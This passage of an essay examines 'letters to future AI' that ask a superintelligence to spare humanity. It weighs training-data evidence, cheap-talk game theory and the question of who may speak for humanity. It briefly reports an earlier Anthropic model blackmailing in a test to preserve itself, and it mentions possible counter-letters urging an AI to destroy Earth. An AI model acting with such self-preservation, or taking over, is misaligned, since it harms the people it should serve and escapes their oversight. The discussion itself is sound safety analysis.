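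In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports similar effects in a more capable system. Training Claude on documents about its constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have, improved its behaviour on unrelated tests. So did training it on stories about AIs acting admirably. Together, the documents and stories could cut some kinds of misbehaviour to less than a third. Anthropic also found that examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better worked well. This is mildly encouraging for people whose letters give reasons, although most of those reasons appeal to the AI's self-interest.

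Other results are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several studies of training on such documents. In one, the effects survived later reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear when developers trained models to reason, and in a third they were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that behaviour learned in the initial training is much harder to remove than behaviour learned later. Nobody knows whether any of these effects would survive an AI's growth into a superintelligence.

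The letters might even do harm, because begging an AI not to kill everyone portrays it as something that might. The helpful documents instead showed AIs considering a bad action and rejecting it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced an earlier model's blackmail in a test mainly to internet text about evil AIs trying to preserve themselves. Years earlier, Turchin worried that a Young AI might read the literature on AI safety as instructions for taking over the world, and he hoped his letter would counteract it.

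Anyone can also write the opposite letter, advising an AI to sterilise Earth. If pleas can influence an AI through its training data, so can that advice. One commenter asked whether LessWrong should allow the counter-letter, and Turchin wrote underneath that he didn't endorse it.

A letter that worked in this way would help in a small way to set the AI's goals before humans lost control. Developers can do far more to set those goals. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Anthropic builds the values in its constitution directly into Claude's training. Someone who wanted future AIs to respect weaker beings would probably achieve more by persuading a developer to add a million good stories to its training data than by posting a letter and hoping it was included. Another commenter suggested pleading with the people building the AI not to build it.

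### Whether a modest request is believable

If a superintelligence wanted to give people what they need but wasn't sure how much that was, it would have to consider whether they were exaggerating. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this sort of problem, now called cheap talk because the speaker can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Their model wasn't about AI, and none of the letters uses it, so it is only an illustration here.

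The speaker's need is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The listener wants to provide that amount, but the speaker wants b more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount the speaker gets and the amount that party wanted the speaker to get.

Suppose b is 1/20 and the speaker needs 0.30. If the listener believed every number, the speaker would ask for 0.35. The listener would learn to subtract 0.05, so the speaker would ask for 0.40, and precise numbers would soon mean nothing. Vaguer messages can still work, because a speaker who exaggerates has to jump to the next message and may get far too much. Crawford and Sobel's result implies that the listener can believe N different messages only if

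2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b at 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the most that can work.

| Message | True need | What the listener provides |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "A moderate amount" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "A lot" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A speaker who needs 0.13 would like 0.18. That is about as far from 0.07 as from 0.30, so the speaker gains nothing by exaggerating. If b is 1/4 or more, even two messages would not work, because everyone would claim to need a lot and the listener would ignore the claims and provide 0.5.

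"A little" is the most precise of the three messages, because a speaker who wants more than he needs has least reason to send it. This is encouraging for people who ask only for Earth, but their request is credible only if they wouldn't gain by overstating what they need. If they would be completely satisfied with Earth, b is zero and they can tell the truth. If they would also like Mars and a few nearby stars, the listener has reason to grant less than they ask for, and might withhold some of what they need.

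*Message to Any Future AI* makes its own request easy to trim. Turchin asks for a millionth of the AI's resources, then points out that this is 100,000 times the value of people's atoms. He has good reasons to want more than bare survival, but an AI that thought people needed only to survive would conclude that he had asked for far too much.

The model assumes that the listener wants to help and that the speaker knows something the listener doesn't. An indifferent superintelligence would ignore honest and exaggerated requests alike, and a superintelligence might understand people's needs better than they do. So the model is more useful for thinking about an early AI that cares slightly about humans and still has to ask them things.

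### Who speaks for humanity

Chakrabarti and Turchin hold different views about their right to send such letters. Chakrabarti says that he and the earlier letter writers obviously don't represent all humanity. He asks the AI to talk to a reasonably representative group of people before replacing anyone, and plans to let others amend his letter through a shared system. Turchin tells the AI to use only the latest version he has authorised. To stop hackers from manipulating the AI with their own messages, he also claims that at least one of several statements about him is true. One of these is that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation.

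He admits that he is acting alone in a way that could be dangerous. Bostrom calls the general problem the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each do something risky without the others' agreement, the person who most overestimates the benefits will probably do it, even if nearly everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. Once developers have trained an AI on a letter, the letter's author can't easily take it back.

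Consulting everyone wouldn't produce one request either. Some people would be delighted to keep Earth, while others want humanity to fill the galaxy and would see keeping only Earth as a terrible defeat. Sutton would urge all of them to welcome their successors. Many people have never considered the question, and some would refuse on religious grounds to bargain over the world. If a majority voted to ask for Earth and give up the stars, the minority could fairly object that nobody had asked them whether to decide it by vote.

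Governments don't have the authority to settle this. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country can claim the Moon or any other celestial body, so no country can give one away. Astronomers who search for alien signals have worried about a similar problem. Since 1989 their voluntary principles have asked anyone who detects a signal not to reply before international consultations, but the principles don't give anybody the right to answer for Earth.

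The treaty of 1868 set a rule for deciding who could give up Sioux land, although Congress ignored it. Humanity has no such rule, so a superintelligence that wanted a signed agreement could choose a few people who liked its terms and call them representative. Chakrabarti proposes that it consult a sample of humans, but it would still choose the sample.

Asking for Earth requires much less authority than giving up humanity's claim to everything else. Anyone may ask a stronger party not to kill their neighbours, and few of those neighbours would object. A cautious letter could therefore ask for Earth without mentioning the stars, which a superintelligence could take without permission anyway. But without a promise to give up the rest, the request would no longer be modest, and the superintelligence would have good reason to expect later requests for other places, such as Mars.
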